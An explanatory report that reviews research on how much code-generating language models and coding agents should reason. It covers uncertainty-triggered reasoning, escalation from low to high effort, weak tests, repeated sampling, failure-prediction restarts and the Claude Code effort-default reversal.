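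The two papers don't show that code models can save the 50 to 70% of tokens that Li and Wang cite. AdaptThink was trained only on mathematics, and its 53% saving is an average over three sets of mathematics problems. AdaCoT's 69% saving was measured on requests from ByteDance's users, and it mostly reflects how few of those everyday requests the model reasoned about (3.18%). AdaCoT's 15 benchmarks include LiveCodeBench and a version of SWE-bench, but the average score mostly reflects other subjects.

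### Reasoning before an uncertain line

A program can have one difficult line among many routine ones. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, developed a method called UnCert-CoT, which decides before each line of code whether the model should reason. It looks at the first token of the line after any indentation, because that token often determines the structure of what follows. One of its two measures of uncertainty is:

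uncertainty = 1 − (probability of the likeliest token − probability of the second likeliest)

Suppose a model is writing the function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. It has written `def closest(numbers):`, and for the start of the next line it gives a probability of 45% to `numbers`, 35% to `best`, 15% to `for` and 5% to `if`. The uncertainty is 1 − (0.45 − 0.35) = 0.90. If the threshold is 0.5, the model has to reason before it writes the line.

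When the model is uncertain about the next line, it writes five short comments, each followed by a possible version of that line. For example, it might write a comment that sorting puts close numbers next to each other, followed by `numbers = sorted(numbers)`, and another about comparing every pair, followed by `best = None`. The software scores each line by averaging, over all its tokens, the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the sorting line scores 0.92 and the other 0.80, the software keeps the sorting line. At the start of the next line, the model might give 96% to one token and 2% to another. The gap is 0.94, so the uncertainty is only 0.06, and the model writes the line without writing comments first.

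The other measure is entropy, which considers the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary:

uncertainty = −(sum of p × log p over all tokens) ÷ log(size of the vocabulary)

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same first line has an entropy score of only about 0.10. A score of 0.2 is equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely tokens. In the experiments, entropy worked best with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.3, so a score of 0.10 would not trigger reasoning. The two measures can disagree about the same line.

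According to *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), token uncertainty is especially informative in code, which needs correct syntax and consistent logic as well as fluent text. But uncertainty can be high when the choice is unimportant, such as whether to name a variable `best` or `closest`. It can also be low when the model is using the wrong algorithm.

Zhu and colleagues tested UnCert-CoT on three models with between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, none of them trained as a reasoning model. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B solved 48.1% of HumanEval directly and 40.8% when the prompt told it to think step by step about every task. It solved 54.2% when the prompt asked for a plan first, and 56.1% with UnCert-CoT. On MHPP, a set of 210 harder problems, the score rose from 24.7% to 26.2%, or by about three problems. The researchers report this as a 6.1% improvement, which is the relative gain.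 Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was stronger to begin with, solved about one more problem on HumanEval and two more on MHPP.

With thresholds below 0.1, the model reasoned before many lines and did worse than with no reasoning. This supports the idea that reasoning in the wrong places can damage code. But the method requires five comments and five versions of each uncertain line, and Zhu and colleagues measured only pass rates, so the results don't show whether it saves tokens.

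### Comparing two quick drafts

If a model gives the same answer to a problem twice without reasoning, the problem may be easy for it. *DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses this agreement to decide whether the model should reason. It generates two drafts with reasoning off and returns the answer if they agree. Otherwise, it turns reasoning on and sets a token budget, which is larger when the model was more uncertain about the tokens in its drafts. A hard cut-off enforces the budget.

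DART requires no extra training of the model. With Qwen3-8B, the drafts agreed on 78% of 500 mathematics problems, and the shared answer was right in 90.8% of those cases. Agreement fell with difficulty, from 97.7% on the easiest problems to 59.7% on the hardest. DART used 35% fewer tokens than reasoning every time, including the tokens in the drafts. Asking the model whether it needed to reason saved only 4%, which fits with Sun and colleagues' finding that models are poor at judging this.

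Comparing two programs is harder than comparing two numbers, because programs with different text can do the same thing. For code, DART runs both drafts on the benchmark's own tests:

| Model and tasks | Never reasons | Always reasons | DART | Answered without reasoning | Fewer reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HumanEval | 60.4% | 59.1% | 78.7% | 54.9% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.9% | 57.6% | 46% |
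| Qwen3-32B, HumanEval | 79.9% | 72.6% | 95.1% | 76.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B, MBPP | 65.8% | 65.8% | 71.2% | 63.0% | 51% |

These gains can't be taken at face value, because the tests that decide whether to accept a draft also grade the final answer. Every accepted program is therefore certain to be graded correct. In effect, DART gets a second attempt whenever its drafts fail, while the methods in the other two columns get only one attempt and can't use the tests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the check isn't independent. They repeated the HumanEval decisions with half of each problem's tests and graded the programs with all of them. With this change, 92.5% of accepted programs were right for the 8-billion-parameter model and 98.1% for the largest, and DART's accuracy fell by at most 3.7 points.

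The scores for constant reasoning are also strange. With reasoning always on, Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.4% on HumanEval, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%. A larger model from the same family should not do so much worse on short functions, so something in the set-up may have lowered its score. DART's lead of 22.5 points over constant reasoning is therefore weak evidence that skipping reasoning improves code.

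The half-test experiment suggests that agreement can identify easy programming tasks if some tests are available. Without tests, software could run both drafts on the same inputs and compare the results, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. However, two drafts can share a mistake. In mathematics, 36 of DART's 59 errors occurred when the drafts agreed on a wrong answer.

### Choosing again during an agent's run

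An agent needs little reasoning to open a known file but may need a lot to work out why a test fails. In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read the agent's history before each step and choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. The agent uses the same model throughout, so it keeps its prompt cache.

The main difficulty was finding out how much effort each step in the training data really needed. With three levels and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible combinations. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem in four stages:

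1. The agent attempts each task several times at high effort, and the researchers keep the shortest successful run.
2. At each step of that run, the agent chooses its next action three times at each effort level.
3. The label for the step is the lowest level that reliably leads to the same action as in the original run. If no level does, the researchers discard the step.
4. A stronger model writes a short explanation for each label, and the small model learns to produce the explanation and the label.

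These labels cover only cases where the earlier steps went well, so the small model can't learn from them what to do after a mistake. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning on whole runs. A successful run scored 5 points, minus a deduction for the effort it used. A failed run got no credit for using little effort, so the small model could not increase its reward by choosing low effort and giving up on the task.

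With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b as the agent, using low effort at every step reduced success by nearly 20 points. ARES used up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens than constant high effort, with little loss of success. The largest saving was on TAU-Bench, where agents use tools to serve customers, and success there rose slightly. The other tests involved online research and operating websites. None of the tests involved software development.

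The labels would be harder to create for coding agents. On a website, one can easily check whether two actions click the same button. But a programmer looking for a bug might sensibly start by running the tests or by opening a related file, and two different edits can both fix the bug. Comparing each action with a single successful run would mark many good choices as wrong, and the small model would learn to select more effort than necessary.

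The financial saving could also be much smaller than 52.7%. In the DeepSWE data, reasoning tokens made up at most 15% of an agent's cost, so removing 52.7% of them would directly save no more than about 8% of the cost. ARES would save more if its choices also led to shorter runs, and less if lower effort made the agent take extra steps.

SWE-Router has been tested on software tasks, but it chooses between models instead of effort settings. A cheap model works on the task for up to four turns. A separate model with 7 billion parameters reads those turns and estimates how likely the cheap model is to succeed. If that likelihood is too low, an expensive model restarts the task without seeing the cheap model's work, because Son and colleagues were concerned that the expensive model would repeat the same mistakes.

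Routing issues between models could save a lot of money. On SWE-bench Verified, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% of the issues at about 78 cents each, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 62.4% at less than 5 cents. Son and colleagues scored routers on how well they combined the two models. A score of 1 meant matching Gemini's success rate at DeepSeek's cost. Their router, SWE-Router, scored 0.627 when it read only the issue description and 0.780 when it also read the first two turns. With GPT-5 mini as the cheap model, the best router that read only descriptions scored 0.565, while SWE-Router scored 0.709 after four turns.

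These results come from only 100 issues held out of the training data. On SWE-Smith, a test made by inserting bugs into real projects, the advantage mostly disappeared. With GPT-5 mini, reading the first turns lowered the score from 0.626 to between 0.482 and 0.547. Son and colleagues think this happened because the projects in their training data differed from those in their test data.

The router's estimates were also weak. Given one issue from SWE-bench Verified that DeepSeek would solve and one that it wouldn't, the router ranked them correctly about 60% of the time with the first two turns and 62% of the time with the description alone. Guessing would achieve 50%. The first two turns improved the trade-off between cost and success, but they didn't make the router better at predicting which issues DeepSeek would solve. With only 100 issues, some of that improvement may be due to chance.

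### Sharing one budget among several tasks

Sometimes the limit applies to a group of tasks. A coding agent may have to review several proposed changes with a fixed number of tokens, and a long review of the first leaves less for the others. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, compare this to an exam in which a student can read all the questions in advance but has to answer them in order. Their aim is to maximize:

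expected number of correct answers, provided that total tokens ≤ budget

Zhao and colleagues trained a model to predict, before each problem, whether its solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. The model can also predict that it won't solve the problem and skip it. They first trained it on examples labelled with the real length of its correct solutions, and labelled a problem "skip" if the model failed it on every attempt. In the reinforcement learning that followed, an answer earned a point only if it was correct and its length matched the prediction.

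For code, the researchers combined an easy task from MBPP, a medium one from HumanEval and a hard one from BigCodeBench. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on 200 such groups with different orders and budgets. The table shows the average number of tasks solved out of three, and the middle column gives the best result from several methods that use the same model without training it:

| Order and budget | Ordinary prompt | Best untrained method | ROI-Reasoning |
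|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks early, 512 tokens | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| Hard tasks early, 256 tokens | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Mixed order, 512 tokens | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Mixed order, 256 tokens | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Easy to hard, 512 tokens | 0.79 | 1.01 | 1.35 |
| Easy to hard, 256 tokens | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

With 512 tokens and the ordinary prompt, putting the easy tasks first raised the score from 0.11 to 0.79, more than half of what ROI-Reasoning gained on the hard-first groups. With 256 tokens and the easy tasks first, a prompt that asked the model to plan before solving did better than ROI-Reasoning. If a developer can rank tasks by difficulty, reordering them may be an easier alternative to training. But ranking them still requires predicting difficulty, and Zhao and colleagues got their rankings from the benchmarks the tasks came from.

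ROI-Reasoning had also trained on other problems from the same three benchmarks, while the untrained methods had not, so part of its lead may come from learning to write shorter or better programs of this kind. The collection contained only hundreds of problems, and all the test groups came from a tenth of them, so the same tasks appeared many times. The budgets were also tiny. ROI-Reasoning had 512 tokens for three programs, while Qwen3-32B's median trace for one short function was several times longer than that. The results show that a small model can learn to ration its output on short tasks, but not whether a current agent could do the same across a day's work.

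### Stopping once the answer has settled

A system can also let the model start reasoning and decide along the way when to stop it. This idea is older than reasoning models. Lee and colleagues cite Adaptive Computation Time, Alex Graves's method for teaching recurrent neural networks, an earlier type of language model, when to halt. They also cite a method that ends part of a language model's calculation early when its confidence is high. Zhao and colleagues describe a more recent technique, budget guidance, which predicts how much reasoning remains and uses the prediction to steer the model.

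One simple way to decide when to stop a model's reasoning would be to check its answer at regular intervals. For example, the software could copy the unfinished reasoning trace every 1,000 tokens, end the reasoning in the copy and have the model answer from it. If the answer stayed the same three times in a row, the software would end the original reasoning. This is easiest to do when the answer is a number. For code, the model would have to write a complete program at every check, and the software would have to check whether it behaved like the previous one.

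Checking every 1,000 tokens adds about 10% to the output for a 100-token function but roughly doubles it for a 1,000-token program, so the checks could use more tokens than they save. The software could instead look for a finished function in the trace, but when Huang and colleagues cut stored traces this way, the effect on accuracy varied by model.

An answer can also stop changing while it is still wrong. A model may draft a program with a flaw, review it several times and approve it each time, like the one that missed "evil.com#" in a web address. Stopping early would save tokens, but the model would lose the chance to find the flaw with more reasoning.

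It is easier to detect that a trace has stopped making progress than to predict how much reasoning a task needs. Twist and colleagues found that nearly all the traces that overflowed repeated a passage, while long traces that led to an answer almost never did. Software that detected such loops could end many useless traces without estimating the task's difficulty, and it would rarely interrupt a productive one. Twist and colleagues detected the loops after the responses were complete, so the accuracy of a live detector would depend on how much repetition it required before stopping the model.

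## Can running the code tell a system when to reason more?

If a system can run code, it can write a program at low effort, run the tests, and use high effort only if a test fails. This strategy, called escalation, relies on test results instead of a prediction of how hard the task is. But the system has to attempt some tasks twice, and it can't detect failures that the tests miss.

### When is escalation cheaper?

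Let L be the cost of a low-effort attempt, H the cost of a high-effort one, and p the chance that the low-effort attempt succeeds. Every task needs the first attempt, and a share of 1 − p also needs the second:

expected cost of escalation = L + (1 − p) × H

Going straight to high effort costs H. If the check is perfect, escalation is cheaper when L + (1 − p) × H < H, which simplifies to:

p > L ÷ H

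On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost was $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at extra-high. Escalating from low to extra-high therefore breaks even when low effort solves about 22% of the tasks. If low effort solves 60%, the expected cost is $0.77, 38% less than starting at extra-high.

Those two averages come only from tasks that the model solved at every setting. Failed runs tend to cost more, so the real break-even point is probably higher. Escalation adds a low-effort run to every task but saves a high-effort run only when the low-effort run succeeds. If a failed low-effort run cost a hypothetical $0.60, the break-even point would rise to 38%.

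The same formula works for waiting time. On those tasks, a user would wait about six minutes for GPT-5.6-sol's output at extra-high effort and, judging by the cost of the output, about one minute at low effort. Escalation would save time on average if low effort solved more than about 16% of the tasks. If it solved 60%, the average wait would be less than three and a half minutes, but a user whose first attempt failed would wait about seven minutes instead of six.

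Escalating from one effort level to another makes little sense when the two cost nearly the same. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a perfect result on the first try in 5 of 18 runs at high effort and 16 of 18 at extra-high. Extra-high effort had a median cost 9 to 29% higher, depending on the set-up. Even with the 29% difference, high effort would have to succeed 78% of the time to justify trying it first, and it succeeded 28% of the time.

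### A trial with eight models

Sun and colleagues evaluated escalation, which they called "naïve laddering", by combining the results of their existing runs rather than running new agents. Each model started at its lowest reasoning level, which was low for most models and high for GLM-5.2. If that attempt failed, the model made one fresh attempt at the highest level tested, and the researchers counted the cost of both. They used the benchmark's own verdict to decide whether an attempt had failed, and assumed that verdict was reliable.

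The table compares escalation on Terminal-Bench with always using the highest level. The full cost includes the user's waiting time, valued at the average US wage.

| Model | Change in token cost | Change in full cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
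| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

All eight models solved more tasks with escalation. GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, Claude Sonnet 5's from 76.1% to 83.0%, and Kimi K3's from 73.0% to 84.3%. But escalation raised the token bill for half of the models. On SWE-Bench Pro with the answer leak closed, it lowered the token bill for seven of the eight models, and the median saving was 15.5%.

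Escalation can raise costs, as it did by 88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An increase that large is possible only if the model's average low-effort run cost at least 88% as much as its average max-effort run, so low effort was not a cheap first try.

The higher success rates are less impressive than they look, because escalation could not do worse than the fixed setting by design. The model retried a task only after failing it, so success at either level counted. The retry also gave the model a second chance to solve the task by luck, which the fixed setting did not offer.

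Sun and colleagues addressed this by using the repeated runs from DeepSWE to compare escalation with two attempts at the same level. Two low-effort attempts solved fewer tasks than escalation for all five models, but two attempts at the top level solved more. The table's last column shows the difference in cost divided by the difference in success.

| Model | Low effort, then top | Top effort twice | Cost of each additional solved task |
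|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 57.1% for $0.31 | 70.6% for $0.43 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 64.6% for $1.69 | 72.0% for $2.38 | $9.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 76.8% for $3.80 | 79.9% for $6.04 | $73 |
| GLM-5.2 (high, then max) | 57.5% for $5.50 | 61.5% for $6.14 | $16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.0% for $10.99 | 64.2% for $17.61 | $127 |

With an equal number of attempts, escalation is cheaper but somewhat less accurate. Whether that is a good trade depends on the model. Luna solves almost none of these long tasks at low effort, so starting there mostly wastes an attempt. With sol, escalating is the better choice unless solving one more task is worth more than about $73.

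A system can also switch to a larger model. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with recorded runs on 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The small GLM-4.7-Flash tried each task first, and the much larger GLM-4.7 started from scratch if that attempt failed the tests or ran out of time. This used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone, and the success rate rose slightly, from 71.2% to 73.4%. The average time per task doubled, from 41.6 to 84.5 minutes, but GPU-hours still fell because the small model needed fewer GPUs.

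Zhou and colleagues argue that the time limit is a good signal of difficulty, but their largest saving came with a limit of 120 minutes, which every run in the study already had. The benchmark's tests therefore probably identified most of the failures, and a developer without such tests couldn't expect the same result.

### When tests accept wrong code

A programmer with a new bug doesn't have a benchmark's hidden tests. The project's existing tests may not cover the bug, and the model may write tests that repeat its own misunderstanding of the task.

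Suppose that low effort solves 60 of 100 tasks, and high effort solves the same 60 plus half of the rest. The tests accept every right program but also 30% of the wrong ones. Of the 40 wrong programs from low effort, 12 pass and the system never retries them. It escalates the other 28 and solves 14. With the costs from the start of this section, the results are:

| | Escalation, perfect tests | Escalation, weak tests | High effort only, weak tests |
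|---|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 80 | 74 | 80 |
| Wrong programs that pass the tests | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Cost per task | $0.77 | $0.62 | $1.24 |

Weak tests make escalation cheaper because incorrect programs can pass them, and the system then stops instead of reasoning more. A company that tracked only its bill and the share of programs that passed would think the system had improved.

A 30% error rate is realistic for some tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared HumanEval's original tests with a stricter, extended set. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old, weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this acceptance rate rose almost in step with ability, perhaps because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

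*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that weaker models were more likely to produce programs that pass the ordinary tests but fail stricter ones. This seems to contradict the point above, but both can be true. If a weak model gets 10 of 100 programs right and the tests accept 1.5% of the 90 wrong ones, about one in eight accepted programs is wrong. If a strong model gets 90 right and the tests accept 31% of the 10 wrong ones, only about one in thirty is wrong. The strong model's accepted programs are more often correct, even though the tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

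Tests from real projects have gaps too. *UTBoost* (2025) found 36 SWE-bench tasks with insufficient tests and added more tests. Of the patches it re-examined, all of which had passed the original tests, 28.4% were wrong in SWE-bench Lite and 15.7% in SWE-bench Verified. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), 36.4% of the clearly incorrect patches were wrong because they made extra, faulty changes to the program's behaviour. Functional tests can also miss security flaws, and would not have triggered escalation for Kimi K3's unsafe file importer.

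A check can also reject correct code. The system then wastes a high-effort run if it escalates, or loses the solution if it makes no second attempt. In one of Iyengar's comparisons, an agent made one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task, and another language model scored its patch. Discarding patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### One slow attempt or several fast ones?

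Instead of reasoning for longer after a failure, a system can make several fast attempts and use tests to choose one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) studied this approach, repeated sampling, with as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then:

chance that at least one of N attempts is right = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, eight attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one correct solution. In practice, attempts at the same problem often fail together. In a mathematics example from Iyengar, a model solved 27% of problems on average. The formula for independent attempts predicts 96% after ten attempts, but the measured rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

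The system also has to recognize the right program. If tests accept every right program and a share f of the wrong ones, and the system picks at random from the accepted programs, Iyengar's formula becomes:

chance of choosing a right program = (p ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p + f × (1 − p)

If 30% of attempts are right (p) and the tests accept 20% of wrong ones (f), the tests accept 44% of all attempts (s), and 68% of those accepted are right (p ÷ s). Eight attempts include a right program 94% of the time, but the system chooses one only about 68% of the time. Better tests would raise that figure, while more attempts would barely change it.

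Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S∗*, improved both the generation and the selection of programs. Their system writes 16 programs for each problem and revises each one up to twice, using the results of the public example tests. To choose between two programs that behave differently, a language model writes inputs that should make their outputs differ, the system runs both programs on those inputs, and the model judges the results. With S∗, GPT-4o mini's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 40.9% to 61.3%, higher than that of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview.

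The method also helped reasoning models, raising the score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output from 69.1% to 85.7%. Revising a single program after seeing its test results brought that model only to 70.1%, so making multiple attempts and choosing between them mattered more. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that independent attempts consistently beat repeated revision on code. But Li and colleagues generate up to 48 programs per problem before selection starts, so their results don't show which approach works better with the same resources.

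In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) made a closer comparison by running two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same hardware, one trained to answer directly and the other to reason. They used visible tests to choose among the programs and separate hidden tests to grade the result. The times are for a batch of 40 problems.

| | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
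| One fast attempt | 77.9%, 17 s | 87.9%, 53 s | 43.8%, 115 s |
| Eight fast attempts | 79.3%, 53 s | 89.9%, 137 s | 53.0%, 199 s |
| One slow attempt | 79.5%, 124 s | 91.2%, 84 s | 51.7%, 186 s |
| Eight slow attempts | 80.9%, 218 s | 92.9%, 193 s | 62.2%, 578 s |

Neither eight fast attempts nor one slow attempt was better on all three sets. On MBPP+, eight fast attempts were about as accurate as one slow attempt and took less than half the time, but on HumanEval+ they were slower and less accurate. On LiveCodeBench, the two differed by 1.3 points, or about two problems. Eight slow attempts were the most accurate on all three sets, so reasoning and repeated attempts can complement each other if the extra time is acceptable.

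The eight attempts took much less than eight times as long because they ran in parallel. A graphics processor spends much of its time loading the model's parameters, and it can load them once for several attempts. A customer who pays by the token still pays full price for the output of all eight. Even so, eight 500-token functions total 4,000 output tokens, less than half as many as one answer with an 8,000-token trace.

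The advantage shrinks when the system isn't given tests. Galanti and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write up to 500 programs for each BigCodeBench task, along with its own tests. At least one program was right on about 80% of the tasks, but the system chose a right one on only 54.7%. Even the best possible rule for choosing programs from these test results would have reached only 61.7%, because on many tasks the right and wrong programs produced the same results. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses fuzzing instead of model-written tests. Software automatically generates inputs that exercise different parts of a program, and the system compares how the candidates behave.

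A system can also make fast attempts first and escalate only if they fail. In *PaT* (2026), a model writes several candidates, and a planner breaks the problem into smaller parts only if all of them fail the tests. A problem is more likely to be hard when several candidates all fail than when a single attempt fails.

### Stopping a run that looks likely to fail

An agent's failed run can be long, so waiting for the final tests before escalating may use a lot of compute. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to predict failure from the issue description and the agent's last eight steps. To train it, they replayed earlier runs and measured how many of the relevant tests each intermediate version of the code passed, but the trained model doesn't need tests to make its predictions.

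The developer decides how many false alarms to allow, where a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. With a target of stopping 5% of such runs, the monitor saved 14.6 to 20.4% of all tokens across four models. The largest saving was for Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. That model normally solves about two thirds of the tasks, so false alarms would lower its success rate by about three percentage points unless the system retried those tasks.

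Wang and colleagues then restarted the stopped runs in two ways. In a cold restart, the agent began again with nothing from the first run. In the other version, the agent also began with an empty history, but it could inspect the code changes from the stopped run and apply them if they looked useful. These are the results with a target of 25% false alarms:

| Model | No restarts | Cold restart | Restart with saved edits | Extra tokens, cold | Extra tokens, saved edits |
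|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% | 9.8% | 36.9% |

The saved edits helped partly because they let the agent recover from false alarms. Among the Qwen3.6-27B runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake, 27.5% failed after a cold restart, but only 8.8% failed when the agent could use its earlier edits. The evaluation used 100 test issues with five runs each, so the gain of 5.2 points for this model is 26 runs out of 500.

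Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, doubt that an early monitor can distinguish good runs from bad ones. Across 147,002 runs, they compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, several kinds of predictor, including an adapted version of the 0.6-billion-parameter monitor, picked the successful attempt about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A monitor can still look accurate across a whole benchmark by detecting hard tasks, but that doesn't show whether restarting would help, because the new run faces the same task.

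They also simulated cold restarts in which both attempts shared a fixed token limit. Continuing the original run solved more tasks and used fewer tokens on average in 216 of 224 settings. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, for example, Qwen3-Coder solved 46.2% of its tasks if it continued and 41.5% if the system restarted the less promising half of its runs after 20,000 tokens. Each restarted attempt had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the project again.

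In both studies, cold restarts had little or no benefit. Neither study shows whether restarting with saved edits is worthwhile, because Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test it, and Wang and colleagues gave each restarted run a fresh budget. A fair test would give an agent that continues without restarting the same number of additional tokens as one that restarts.

Other work also suggests that a second attempt should build on the first. *FC-SWE* (2026) trained an agent on second attempts that included information about the first failure. The agent solved 41.7% of tasks on the first attempt and 52.8% within two, so its second attempt solved 19.0% of the tasks it had failed. For a version trained without that information, the figure was 12.6%. *SWE-Replay* (2026) cut the cost of making several attempts at a task by up to 17.4% by reusing parts of earlier runs.

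The timing of a restart matters too. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated the chance of success from different points in recorded runs. Restarting at the best point for each run would have raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while always restarting at step 10 would have lowered it by 7 points. The decisive mistake was usually the step where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis, often while doing something harmless such as searching for a file. Making these estimates required running the agent many times from each point, which would be impractical for a system in everyday use.

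## Who should choose the setting: the user, the product or the model?

A system can try again at higher effort when a test fails, but the failure doesn't show how much a correct program is worth or how long the programmer is willing to wait. The user can judge that for each task, the company that makes the coding tool can set a default for everyone, or the model can decide how much to reason as it works. Anthropic and OpenAI each tried more than one of these arrangements between August 2025 and late 2026, and both reversed a decision after complaints or a fall in use.

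### The Claude Code default

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, ran the model at high effort unless the user picked another level. Some users reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much less delay on most tasks. Medium effort also made users' allowances last longer.

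Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program. In the list of changes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, it called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and told users how to change it. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector. It had also brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that asks for deeper reasoning on a single turn, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the high default on April 7 and called the March change "the wrong tradeoff". Users had told it they would rather start with more intelligence and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks.

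The episode shows that a default largely determines what people use, even when the program tells them about the alternatives. It is much weaker evidence of what they prefer. Someone who stays on medium may like it, or may not want to think about settings. The complaints are just as hard to interpret, because satisfied users rarely write in, and Anthropic gave no figures for either group. A better test would assign new users to medium or high at random and count how many switch. If far more people moved from medium to high than the other way, that would be good evidence that users prefer high.

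A separate bug also contributed to the complaints. On March 26, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, Claude Code deleted earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The deletions also interfered with prompt caching, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

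The medium default lasted 34 days, and the bug was active for the last 12 of them. The bug can't have caused the complaints from the first three weeks, but it may have caused many of those just before the reversal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes a research manager at Microsoft who had set effort to max and still found Claude "extremely sloppy". His problems could have come from the bug but not from the lower default.

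Nolan also describes a widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. It found that between late February and early March, Claude began to read fewer files before editing and to stop or ask for permission more often. Lower effort tends to have these effects, but the default changed only on March 4, which doesn't quite match those dates. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis was probably based partly on misread data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning trace.

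### What users know and what they can't check

The best argument for letting users choose is that they know things about a task that its description leaves out. A programmer knows whether a script will run once or handle payments for years, and whether anyone will review it. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a guide to Claude Code, bases its advice on such facts. It recommends low effort for quick exchanges where the user reviews each result, medium for features with a clear scope, and high for work where edge cases are likely. Max is for hard problems that Claude should work through alone, such as finding security vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, Claude made more choices on its own at higher levels, so the best level depends partly on how much control the programmer wants to keep.

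A user can know what is at stake without knowing how much reasoning the task needs. Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is a credence good, a term the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973 for something whose buyers can't judge, even after buying it, whether they needed it. After a repair, for example, a car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. Because the mechanic knows more than the owner both before and after the sale, the mechanic can do unnecessary work or charge for work that never happened.

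Like the car owner, a user who pays for high effort and gets a working program can't tell whether low effort would have been enough. If the program fails, the user can't tell whether another level would have succeeded. Repeating the task at a different level would give some evidence, but the two results might differ only by chance, and for a single task the answer is rarely worth a second run.

Sun and colleagues want companies to make their charges for reasoning verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls, including the token budget and the length of an agent's run. Developers who use Anthropic's API can see the number of reasoning tokens in each response, so it is slightly too strong to say, as Sun and colleagues do, that users can't observe how much reasoning they receive. In an example from Anthropic, reasoning accounts for 312 of 348 output tokens. The customer pays for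 all 312 even if the API returns only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, so the customer has to trust the company's count.

A company could let an outside auditor compare its bills with its records. The audit would catch charges for tokens that the model never generated, but it wouldn't show whether a program needed all 312 tokens. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that accurately billed reasoning can still be unnecessary. Most of them work at Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models and competes with the companies they criticize, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

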